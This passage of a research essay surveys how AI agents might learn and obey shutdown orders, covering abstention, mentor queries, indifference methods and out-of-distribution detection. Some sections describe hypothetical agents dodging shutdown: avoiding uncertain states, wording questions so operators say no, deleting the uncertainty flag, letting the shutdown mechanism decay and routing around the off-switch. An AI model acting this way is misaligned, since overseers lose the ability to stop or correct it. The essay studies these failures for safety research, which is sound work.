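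If such a procedure exists, then when we run it on the easy cases, it will correctly return "yes" in some case that people hadn't labelled. We can add that case to the easy set and run the procedure again, with a new model if necessary, to find another. If this always works, the process can stop only when it has found every case where the answer is "yes". A small set of labels from familiar situations would then have produced an oracle for the concept in all situations, including some that no human understands.

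On this argument, the result is absurd because people extend their concepts to suit their purposes. If a machine turned objects into their mirror images, molecule by molecule, a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original to its owner, but a mirror-image dog would look healthy and then starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. A learner has to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to tell that the change matters for "the dog is healthy" but not for "the diamond is in the safe". Labels from ordinary cases don't contain that information.

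Settling one new case per round doesn't guarantee that the procedure will ever cover all the cases. If the agent has worked at temperatures up to 25 degrees, the procedure could extend the range to 25.5, then 25.75, then 25.875, and never reach 26. A stronger condition, such as settling a fixed share of the remaining cases each round, would prevent this but is harder to meet. Small errors also add up. If each round independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that a thousand rounds are all correct is 37%. One could require agreement between models that use different sensors, but those models would still share the same labels and many of the same blind spots.

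A more basic objection is that a learner can't gain information by labelling its own examples. Anything it concludes after a thousand rounds already followed from the original labels and its assumptions. For example, after the drills the KWIK learner is certain only about 000 and 111. If it labels those states itself and adds them to its data, it eliminates no rules, because all the surviving rules agreed on them. It meets the first condition but fails the second, and the process stops immediately. Once the operator has labelled 101 and 100, only V survives and the learner is an oracle for all eight states. This is possible because the list of five rules supplied the missing information.

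The first condition can't hold without assumptions like these, because where two rules that fit the labels disagree, either could be right. Defenders of the idea can object that the same reasoning would rule out learning in general, yet people learn one another's concepts from a handful of examples. They do, but they share a great deal of background, and nobody proves that they never misunderstand each other. The argument therefore seems to me to overstate the limits on what learners can do, though it seems right that a guarantee never to extend a concept wrongly has to rest on something besides the labels.

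Another reply is that not every case has a true answer. The concept may not cover some situations, as when somebody grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the safe. A learner could then answer the easy cases and some of the harder ones, and return "ambiguous" for the rest. The process would stop where the concept no longer applies, so it would not produce an oracle. An agent could still use such a learner by choosing plans that keep it in states where the answer is clear.

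This removes the need for an oracle, but the learner must still find the edge of the concept. The mirror-image dog looks like a clear case of a healthy dog to anyone who hasn't heard of mirror-image molecules. Likewise, a state in which only N has changed may look like ordinary operation with one irrelevant difference. To return "ambiguous" there, the learner needs some reason to think that credentials might matter to shutdown and that wall colour does not. A learner that treats every difference as a possible edge needs no such reason, but it can apply the concept to almost no new cases.

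The operators may not know where the boundary of the shutdown concept is either. When one of them first revokes the agent's credentials, perhaps to keep it out of a single database, nobody may have decided whether that counts as an order to stop all work. If the agent returns ⊥, the operators have to decide, and their answer settles the concept for later cases. An agent that extends the concept by itself makes that decision for them, and they may not find out what it decided until they revoke its credentials in an emergency.

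## What the agent does after it abstains

In the KWIK protocol, the label arrives as soon as the learner abstains by returning ⊥. A deployed agent is usually in the middle of a task when it abstains, and the operator may take an hour to reply. Until then the agent must either keep working, which in practice ignores what may be a shutdown order, or pause, which partly obeys it.

### Four responses to ⊥

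An agent operating a crane might return ⊥ while a load is hanging over a street. It could ask the operator and hold the load still until an answer comes, or it could continue the lift. It could also take a default action that its designers consider safe, such as lowering the load to the nearest clear ground, or shut down at once, as if it were certain it had been ordered to.

| Response | Operator answers quickly | Operator is slow or absent | Stopping midway is dangerous |
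|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | short delay | work stops for as long as the wait lasts | waiting prolongs the danger |
| Continue | brief disobedience if the order was real | long disobedience if the order was real | the agent reaches a safe stopping point, if the task has one |
| Default safe action | a little lost work | work stops, but in a safe condition | depends on whether the default suits this state |
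| Shut down | a needless restart if there was no order | work stops until somebody restarts the agent | may cause the accident |

This example uses invented penalties to illustrate how much the delay matters. Each minute of idleness adds 1 point if there was no order, and each minute of work against a valid order adds 100. Each minute with the load in the air adds 20, because it endangers people below. Setting the load down takes five minutes, whether on the roof as planned or on the ground. The agent puts the probability of an order at 10%, and the operator will be away for an hour. Holding the load for that hour adds 1,254 points on average. Finishing the lift and carrying on with other work adds an average of 700, and lowering the load to the ground and then idling adds an average of 154. If the operator answers within a minute, none of the three options adds more than 30 points on average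 before the answer arrives.

Shutting down at once could leave the load hanging with nobody at the controls. Once the load is on the ground, though, shutting down has an advantage over idling, because an idle agent keeps its credentials and network access. An operator who gave the order because they suspected tampering would want it to lose both. But anyone who can create an unfamiliar state can stop an agent that shuts down whenever it is unsure.

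The agent can use these responses in sequence: it lowers the load, asks, idles, and shuts down if nobody has answered by a deadline. The deadline matters in state 001, where the button and network are dead and the operator gives the order in person. A question sent over the network will reach nobody, and the operator next to the machine may not know about it. With a deadline, the agent still shuts down, though late.

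Choosing what to do after abstaining is much easier when the agent has a safe default. A surgical robot halfway through an operation may not have one, in which case someone has to tell it what to do next.

### Asking a mentor when mistakes are permanent

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees on reward try every option and learn from the bad ones, which works only if the agent can later recover from its errors. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can only guess, and it cannot undo a wrong guess.

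At each of T steps, their agent observes a state, described by n numbers, and may ask a mentor, who shows it the action they would take there instead of giving a label. If the mentor is an operator who has just ordered a shutdown, they would choose "shut down". The agent never sees any rewards.

The central assumption is what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s and μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after taking action a in s. Then for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

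|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

In words, copying what the mentor did in a nearby state is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far the current state is from states it has stored. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but its policy must belong to a known class with finite VC dimension d, which again assumes a form of realizability. The environment also can't concentrate too much on particular states, so no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution. A stricter limit on the policy class removes the need for this last condition.

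The algorithm combines a default learner, which predicts the mentor's actions, with a test for familiarity:

1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. If the agent has stored a state within distance ε of this one in which the mentor took the proposed action, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor shows it, and stores the state with the mentor's action.
4. It also asks at random, k times on average over the run, to train the default learner.

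Let R be the expected number of wrong proposals. When the agent follows one, the mentor has already taken the same action in a state at most ε away, so the chance of catastrophe rises by at most Lε. Over the whole run, these increases add up to at most LεR.

The number of questions is limited for a related reason. Each question in step 3 follows either a wrong proposal or a right one. Wrong proposals happen R times on average. If the proposal was right, the new state is more than ε from every stored state with the same action, and a bounded region has room for only about 1/εⁿ points that far apart.

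Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The added risk of catastrophe, relative to the mentor, is then at most of order

L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ)

and the number of questions is at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

where D is the diameter of the region the agent visits, and the bound uses the average of Dⁿ. As T grows, the total risk shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps in which the agent asks.

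They also bound regret, which here means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each starts in the same state and runs separately for T steps. Some researchers instead compare the two only in states the agent reaches. By that standard, an agent in Hell has no further regret, because all its options are equally bad. Under the stricter measure, regret is at most of order L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ), so the average regret per step goes to zero. Earlier results of this kind assumed a finite set of states, which the agent could eventually ask about one by one.

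The powers of T show how quickly the guarantee weakens as descriptions get longer. The table leaves out constants and the bracketed terms, most of which would make the figures worse.

| Numbers per state (n) | Questions in a million steps | Risk factor after a million steps | Steps until the risk factor is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 178,000 | 0.18 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 | 10⁴⁴ |

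Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that its bounds barely improve on linear growth when n is large. They suggest that starting with a set of the mentor's past decisions could help a lot, because the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space.

For a shutdown concept, I would worry most about the assumption of local generalization. A raised hand may change a few hundred pixels in a camera image and turn "carry on" into "stop". Then either L is enormous, which makes the bounds useless, or the encoding has to place those two images far apart. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, where a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless and a 3.1 mm spot is not, and reply that a better encoding would treat the two as dissimilar. That is fair, but an encoding that puts every valid order far from every non-order must already be mostly able to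 recognise orders. They acknowledge that measuring distances perfectly is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

No value of L is large enough for an order that the agent doesn't record, such as the revocation of its credentials. The model also requires the mentor to answer before the agent acts, so it doesn't cover the crane operator who is away for an hour.

### Abstaining with nobody to ask

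*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The origin is a fully familiar input where committing is worthwhile, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is.

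The feedback is the reverse of a KWIK learner's, because this agent learns something only when it commits. Some exploration is therefore necessary, and two theorems show the difficulty. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. (Regret is now the reward lost compared with making the better choice in every round.)

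The other theorem covers a stream in which every input is at distance T from familiar inputs. Two reward functions fit what the agent knows at the start. Under one, committing always earns 1. Under the other, the reward falls by L for every unit of distance, so committing earns 1 − LT. Take L = 1 and T = 1,000. An agent that commits even once loses 999 if the second function is true, and an agent that never commits misses out on 1,000 in total if the first is true. Either way, its worst-case expected regret grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent has no choice but to abstain every time.

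When inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, they can do better. Their algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cubes and commits in each cube until the rewards show that committing there is harmful. Its expected regret is at most of order

(L + s²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr[distance ≥ ln T]

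where s measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the reward the agent gives up by abstaining on distant inputs. For any fixed distribution the whole bound grows more slowly than T, but the logarithms are expensive. An agent that always abstains has regret of at most T. Ignoring constants, the first term drops below T only after about 24 million rounds with one feature, and after about 10²⁰ rounds with two.

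Inside the ball, the agent learns which inputs are harmful by committing and suffering the loss. Liaw and Plaut allow these errors because they are bad but not catastrophic. A shutdown agent built this way would learn about an unfamiliar kind of order only if it ignored the order and somebody then lowered its reward. It also needs a way to abstain that is always safe, and the crane with a load over the street has none until the load is down.

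### Planning for the worst plausible world

The idealised agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* decides how to act cautiously and when to ask. It assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which predict observations and rewards. Starting with the most probable, it selects models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, and picks the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

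Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and only the third predicts that continuing to work after a revocation leads to a long run of very low reward. With β = 0.85, the agent considers the first two models and keeps working. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third and so has a reason to stop. A low-probability model can therefore change what the agent does, but only if it is among the models the agent considers and it predicts low reward.

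The agent decides whether to hand control to its mentor by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It then works out how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The agent defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero, which means it can't find a plan that avoids the worst outcome in every model it considers.

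The guarantees assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the models, which is a mild assumption only if the class of models is too large to compute with. The guarantee against unprecedented events covers only the agent's own actions, so the mentor may still cause one. The probability of deferring tends to zero, but the theorem gives no rate, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many questions the agent will ask in a million steps. The bound from Plaut and colleagues does allow that estimate.

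### Keeping harm at a chosen rate

Another approach lets the designer name an acceptable rate of harm and has the agent adjust its caution to meet it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the agent a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring, and a group of overseers, which may be smaller AI models. Each overseer i gives every action a a score qᵢ(a). The agent picks the action with the highest value of

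U(a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U(a) is the agent's own score. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good. An action pays a penalty to the extent that their scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline. After each step the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

λ ← λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of each adjustment. If the baseline never does harm and every other action has a positive penalty, some level λ̄ is high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. Overman and Bayati use this to prove that after t steps, starting from λ₀, the total loss is at most

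α · t + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1

The bound holds for any sequence of states, including one an adversary chooses. If reports of harm arrive up to D steps late, the bound rises by only D.

They tried the method on text adventure games whose options are labelled for ethical violations. In one game, with targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the average violation rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% over ten runs of 100 steps each. Without the penalty, the rate was 21.5%. The control therefore works reasonably well when violations are common enough to guide it.

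Unusual shutdown orders are too rare for the bound to be useful. Let λ̄ = 2, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, and count each missed order as a loss of 1. With a target of 1%, the bound allows 10,021 missed orders in a million steps. With a target of one in 100,000, it allows 31, although only ten of the million states contain an unusual order. The update rule also makes the agent less cautious the longer nothing goes wrong. At a target of 1%, one missed order raises λ by 0.099, and 99 uneventful steps bring it back down. The agent is therefore least cautious when an order comes after a quiet year. If nobody reports the missed order, λ continues to fall. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement the monitoring of individual actions.

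*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method for deciding how far an agent may depart from an existing safe policy. The method limits the ratio between the probabilities that the new and old policies give to an action, and uses data from the old policy to set the limit. According to the paper, the resulting guarantee is well suited to deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population, but less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context. An operator who gives one order in an emergency needs assurance about the particular action.

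### Whether the agent gains by asking

So far the agent has asked whenever its procedure required a question. An agent that plans for reward may get more of it by not asking. Suppose it expects a reward of 100 for finishing its job and nothing after a shutdown. If there is a 10% chance that the operator will reply "yes, that was an order", each question lowers its expected reward by 10. The agent could avoid states in which its classifier returns ⊥. It could send the question at three in the morning, or word it so that the operator is likely to say no. If it can modify itself, it could remove the flag. The classifier's guarantee would still hold in all these cases, because it covers only the labels the classifier gives to the states it receives.

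In the model of Soares and colleagues, a correction called *utility indifference* removes the agent's gain from influencing the button, but it also stops anything that happens after a press from affecting the agent's expected utility. If ordinary work yields 100 units of utility and maintaining the shutdown mechanism reduces that by 1, the agent gets 99 by maintaining it and 100 by letting it decay.

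According to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a utility-indifferent agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment it uses only during shutdown, to make sure it receives the correct instruction, or to avoid building other agents that don't obey. A communication channel used only to ask whether something was a shutdown order is an example of such equipment. Designers might do better to have the agent ask through a channel it also needs for its ordinary work, although it could still learn to leave out the questions about shutdown.

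A later version, *causal indifference*, has the agent evaluate plans as if an outside intervention had set the instruction. The agent then has reason to prepare for either instruction, so it would keep the shutdown mechanism working. But Carey and Everitt point out that the agent still has no incentive to inform the operator properly. If an intervention sets the instruction, the operator's knowledge can't improve that instruction, so the agent gains nothing by telling the operator that the load is over a street.

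They propose a stronger standard, *shutdown instructability*, with three conditions:

- The agent is obedient: if the human requests shutdown, it shuts down with certainty.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given what they know.
- It is cautious: shutting it down would do no harm on average.

They prove that any agent that meets all three has non-negative expected value for the human, where zero is neutral. The third condition closes a loophole, since an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that a vigilant operator would never stop it. It also changes how we should think about the crane. An agent that can only stop safely at certain moments has a problem with its plan, and it should deal with that before it ever returns ⊥, for example by choosing a route that avoids the street. (Because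 the condition is an average, it still tolerates some bad moments.)

The second condition comes closest to requiring the agent to ask questions, because an operator who doesn't know what is happening is unlikely to be vigilant. But the conditions are standards for judging behaviour and don't explain how to produce it. The algorithm that Carey and Everitt propose needs estimates of vigilance and caution, which depend on human values. They also report that no existing algorithm gave systems an incentive to accept correction in every plausible toy example.

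### Making the answer worth having

An agent that is unsure what its operator wants has a reason to ask if it expects the answer to help. This is the idea behind *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries to serve a human whose values it doesn't know.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 to the operator with probability 60% and −20 with probability 40%. Acting without asking is worth −2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the operator knows which case holds, asking is worth 6, because the agent will go ahead only when the plan is good. The agent should therefore ask as long as asking itself takes away less than 6 of that value. If the probability of the good case rises to 99%, acting is worth 9.7 and asking 9.9, so asking is no longer worthwhile if it takes away more than 0.2. The incentive to ask disappears as the agent becomes confident, even if its confidence is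 unjustified.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make an agent ignore human advice. The agent chooses between a safe path, worth 1 to the human, and a risky path, equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which and can advise the agent. In 10% of games, however, a sign error in the reward function makes the agent value the risky path at 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the agent takes the risky path whatever the human recommends. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which outweighs any possible gains in the other games.

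Adding a shutdown command helps if obedience is hard-coded, but not if the agent decides whether to obey by consulting the same faulty reward function. With hard-coded obedience, the human recommends the safe path and orders a shutdown if the agent takes the other one, which gives an average result of 0.9. But the losses return if the agent can route around the one state in which the command works. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which gives the agent as much reward for shutting down as it would have earned by continuing from that state. A small difference in reward then decides whether the human can stop the agent. The agent lets the human stop it if the detour is slightly less rewarding than the direct route, and takes the detour if dismantling the shutdown button yields some useful parts.

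This is the missing-hypothesis problem again, now in the agent's goals. The faulty agent is uncertain about the risky path, but it doesn't consider that its reward function might have the wrong sign, just as the five shutdown rules didn't include "V or N". Carey therefore wants systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. A module that forces the agent to pause on ⊥ could be such a module, provided the agent can't plan to avoid the states that trigger it.

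Letting an agent communicate more may not make it defer more, even if its goals are exactly right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a human and an AI that share the same payoff but have different information. More communication never lowers the payoff they can achieve together, but a limited amount can make the AI defer less in optimal play. For instance, a short message from the operator may give the agent the one fact it needs to combine with what it alone knows and decide for itself. Deciding without the operator is an improvement if the agent's goals are right, but it is a loss of control if they contain an error like the one in Carey's example.

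Among these designs, only the agent that is uncertain about human values asks because the answer is worth something to it. The agent of Plaut and colleagues and the pessimistic agent each ask because a fixed rule requires it. The pessimistic agent plans as if it will act alone from then on, so it sees no gain in avoiding future questions or in keeping the mentor within reach. No theorem here covers an agent that has a learned shutdown concept, can predict when that concept will return ⊥, and plans with a reward function that may be wrong. Such a theorem would have to show that the agent does worse by its own reward function when it avoids the question, even when that function is wrong.

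## How well neural networks recognise what they do not know

An agent can ask, wait or put down its load only after its learner returns ⊥, and in most current systems that learner would be a neural network. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple hypothesis classes, and there still appears to be none for large networks. Enumeration would have to compare every setting of the weights that fits the labels, and a network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 settings. The 2026 learner from Blanchard and colleagues also starts with the entire class, so it has the same problem.

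### What theory now covers

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel and colleagues apply Rejectron separately at each step of a task. The number of recorded runs their bound requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, tasks of 1,000 steps, costs of at most 1 and an allowed regret of 0.1, the formula still gives about two quadrillion runs from each environment, ignoring constant factors.

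The biggest change since 2016 is in the coarser task of accepting or refusing a whole batch of new inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The learner builds a list of features from the training inputs and the new ones, chosen so that some weighted sum of the features is close to a function that is accurate on both sets. It then fits its own weighted sum to the training labels. The difference between the two sums is also a weighted sum of the features, so its mean square depends on the inputs only through the average products of pairs of features. If those averages nearly match in the two samples, a small difference on the training inputs implies a small difference on the new ones, and the learner accepts the batch.

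The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, if the training inputs are bounded and well behaved, but it grows quickly with depth. Suppose "order" is 1, "no order" is 0, and one state in 100,000 contains an order. A network that always returns 0 has a root-mean-square error of 0.0032, so the tolerance must be smaller than 0.0032 to exclude that network. The bound on running time at that tolerance is more than 2^1,000 steps for networks with four hidden layers, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires outputs that change gradually as the input changes, so it suits temperature forecasts better than yes-or-no labels.

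*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a PQ learner, which rejects individual inputs. It works if two simple polynomials, one always above the true rule and one always below, are nearly equal on average. The bound on its error in use includes the classifier's training error multiplied by a parameter R greater than 1. With R = 10, a training error of 0.1% contributes 1% to the bound, and other terms add to that. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the option to abstain can bring exponential savings for an active learner that uses specially constructed classes of networks. None of these results guarantees that a large network will never return a wrong label.

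Engineers therefore use substitutes. Each resembles one of the provable methods but drops something that its proof needs.

### Thresholds on confidence

A classifier network ends with one number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A network's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any class, and the simplest method abstains by returning ⊥ when this falls below a threshold. This imitates Chow's rule, but Chow assumed that the machine could compute the true probabilities. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to build a selective classifier from a trained network so that its error stays below a chosen level with high probability. Their guarantee doesn't require the true probabilities, but it does require that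 inputs in deployment resemble the labelled examples used to set the threshold.

Two tiny networks show what happens otherwise. The "order" logit exceeds the "no order" logit by 12B − 6 in the first network and by 4(B + M + V) − 6 in the second.

| State | Network that uses only B | Network that weighs all three equally |
|---|---|---|
| 000 (seen in training) | no order, 99.8% | no order, 99.8% |
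| 001 (order in person) | no order, 99.8% | no order, 88% |
| 110 (intruder with stolen key) | order, 99.8% | order, 88% |
| 111 (seen in training) | order, 99.8% | order, 99.8% |

With a threshold of 95%, the second network abstains in all six new states and the first in none. Both behave identically in the drills, so the designer can't tell from the drills whether training has produced the first or the second.

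Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how often confidence fails to flag novel images in real networks. They tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and set each classifier's confidence threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the classifiers also accepted more than 60% of novel images. At that rate, an agent that met a million states, ten of them with unusual orders, would stop to ask in about 50,000 ordinary states and label about six of the ten orders without asking.

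A network's confidence is a poor test of novelty partly because the network can be unsure how to label a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and confidence barely separated these from novel images. A random novel image received lower confidence than a random photograph of several objects only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Li, Lu and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to detect novelty. It would matter less for a shutdown concept, because the agent should also ask about familiar states that are ambiguous.

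Their result for text should be read with similar care. They took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on two other datasets. With the threshold set the same way, it accepted over 95% of the examples in SNLI and over 92% in the other dataset. But SNLI has the same task and labels that BART was trained on, so the model may have been right to answer.

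Heng and Soh's score, a ratio of two densities, did better than existing scores on inputs whose appearance had changed but whose labels had not, a case that earlier work on selective classification had largely neglected. The improvement also held for CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, but the score still needs labelled examples of the classifier's errors.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

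An ensemble is a group of networks, usually trained on the same labels from different random starting points. The agent averages their probabilities and can also measure how much they disagree. Suppose four of five networks put the probability of an order at 0% and the fifth puts it at 100%. The average is 20%, and all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. If each network had instead returned 20%, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. The difference matters because more labels might settle a disagreement but cannot remove randomness in the outcome itself.

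An ensemble imitates the unanimous vote of a KWIK learner, but it includes only the few hypotheses that training produced, not every hypothesis that fits the labels. Training may also lead to the same shortcut every time. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of producing rule V and otherwise produces B. Then there is a 77% chance that all the networks in an ensemble of five return "no order" to the operator in 001. With 50 networks the chance falls to 8%, but a larger ensemble won't help if training never produces V.

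Li, Lu and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though novel inputs can still appear. They trained the last layer of a network to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks while tracking uncertainty about that layer's weights. As they added training images, the uncertainty shrank and the network became worse at detecting other kinds of image.

This is a strong objection to using disagreement to detect novelty, but a weaker one to using it to check whether a learner's labels determine the answer. More drills eliminate none of the five shutdown rules, so an ensemble that represented the whole version space would still disagree in 001. If the labels had eliminated every rule but the true one, the learner would be right to stop asking about new states. Agreement can mislead when the true rule was never among the candidates, or when the ensemble has lost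 rules that still fit the labels.

### Distance in the network's features

The next method looks inside the network. The layer before the logits describes each input by a list of numbers, its features. For each label c, the designer computes the average feature list μ_c over the training inputs, and a shared matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. A new input with features e gets the score

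min over c of: (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

The score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest label's average, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the features normally vary a lot. The agent returns ⊥ if the score is too high.

Like the conservative boundary or density rule it imitates, the method needs no list of hypotheses, but it loses the description that made "close" meaningful. Training does little to preserve features that don't help predict the training labels. If the network keeps only B and discards M and V, then 001 has the same features as 000, and a distance check will treat it as ordinary operation. Even if an agent's raw logs record a credential revocation, its learned features may not, and in that case no rule for abstaining can help.

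Li, Lu and colleagues produced this effect by training a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped almost completely, because training had not required it to tell them apart. A random dog image scored as more novel than a random familiar image only 54% of the time.

Detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and novel images show how much any feature-based method could achieve. Even for the largest model compared, a vision network pretrained on internet-scale data, some novel images were impossible to separate from familiar ones, which left an error of over 5%. Larger models help, but slowly. Using only the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis method by more than ten percentage points on average. But those directions depended on the kind of novelty, and the best ones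 for one test set made detection worse on others. Methods that combined features with logits were not consistently better than methods that used either alone.

Designers can instead train the network on examples of unfamiliar things. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third category, "unknown". It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. They also tested *outlier exposure*, which trains a network to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images. Detection improved on most tests with new categories, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. An agent trained this way on staged emergencies might learn to recognise similar emergencies but become worse at recognising an ordinary order in bad lighting.

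### Networks trained to disagree

Members of an ordinary ensemble disagree by chance, whereas DivDis (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains for disagreement. It gives one network several output heads and trains them all to fit the labelled data while making their predictions on unlabelled new data as independent of one another as possible. A few extra labels are then enough to choose which head to keep. In the shutdown example, one head would ideally learn B and another V.

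Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a similar method, the Detectron, directly on Rejectron:

1. Start with a trained classifier f, its labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled new inputs.
2. Train a second classifier g to fit the training labels and to differ from f on the new inputs.
3. Train further classifiers to differ from f on whatever inputs the earlier ones left undisputed.
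4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a batch of fresh inputs from the training distribution.
5. Report a shift if the classifiers learned to dispute clearly more of the new batch than of the familiar one.

With two labels, g differs from f by returning the other label. With N labels, the loss pushes g to spread its probability evenly over the N − 1 labels that f did not choose. As in Rejectron, disagreeing with f on the whole new batch counts for less than fitting one more training label.

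Step 4 is necessary because a flexible network can learn to dispute almost any input. Rejectron's proof assumes an exact search for the best-scoring rule in a class of limited complexity. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, may fail to find V even if V is available, or may find a strange rule that disputes ordinary states. The comparison with familiar inputs gives some protection against finding a strange rule, but not against failing to find V.

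Ginsberg and colleagues report that their method detected shifts better than existing ones on images and tables of data, especially with as few as ten new inputs. That is impressive for detecting a change in a whole batch, but a shutdown order may be a single state. Suppose f uses B and the new batch contains six ordinary states and four orders given in person. If g learns V, it disagrees with f on four of the ten. If no classifier disagrees with f on the familiar batch, all four disagreements would fall in the new batch by chance only about 4% of the time. If the new batch contained only one order given in person, the single disagreement would fall there by chance half the time, so the test would not detect a shift.

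### A different dataset and a moved coin

Most of these experiments test whether a network can detect that an image comes from a different collection than its training images. This can be easy when the collections differ in many ways. But an unusual shutdown order might differ from ordinary operation in only one small detail that changes the correct label.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested something close to this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The coin is always at the far right of the level in training but can be anywhere in testing, and the trained agent jumps over it and runs to the right-hand wall. "Get the coin" and "reach the wall" fit the training levels equally well, just as V and B fit the drills.

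One experiment let the agent ask an expert what to do, and compared several rules for when to ask across 1,000 levels. Five rules used uncertainty about the next action. Two others used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, on either the raw screen or the agent's internal features. All seven did better than never asking. But under the five uncertainty rules, the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random, at the same overall rate, did much better than those five rules and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

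To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules directly on the test levels, which a real designer could not do. The first used the screen as input. It triggered requests for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second used only the original agent's features, and it triggered requests less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to trigger them near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. If so, no detector that uses only those features could have detected that the coin had moved.

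Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, summarises a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which each request hands control to the expert for the rest of the level. Low confidence in the next action was now one of the two best triggers, along with asking with a fixed probability at every step. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than a coin toss at the start of each level. Plaut notes that asking with some probability at every step works because reaching the wall does no harm and a long time without success is a reason to ask. An agent that ignores a shutdown order gets no such sign, since its work goes on as well as before.

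A moved coin is visible on the screen, but some changes don't affect the agent's input at all. An agent that records only an operator's name, for example, can't detect that she has left the company. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that without labels from the new period, only a shift in the inputs can be identified. A better network can't remove that limit, so somebody has to tell the agent about the change, or the agent has to ask about states that look familiar.

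### Language models that should not answer

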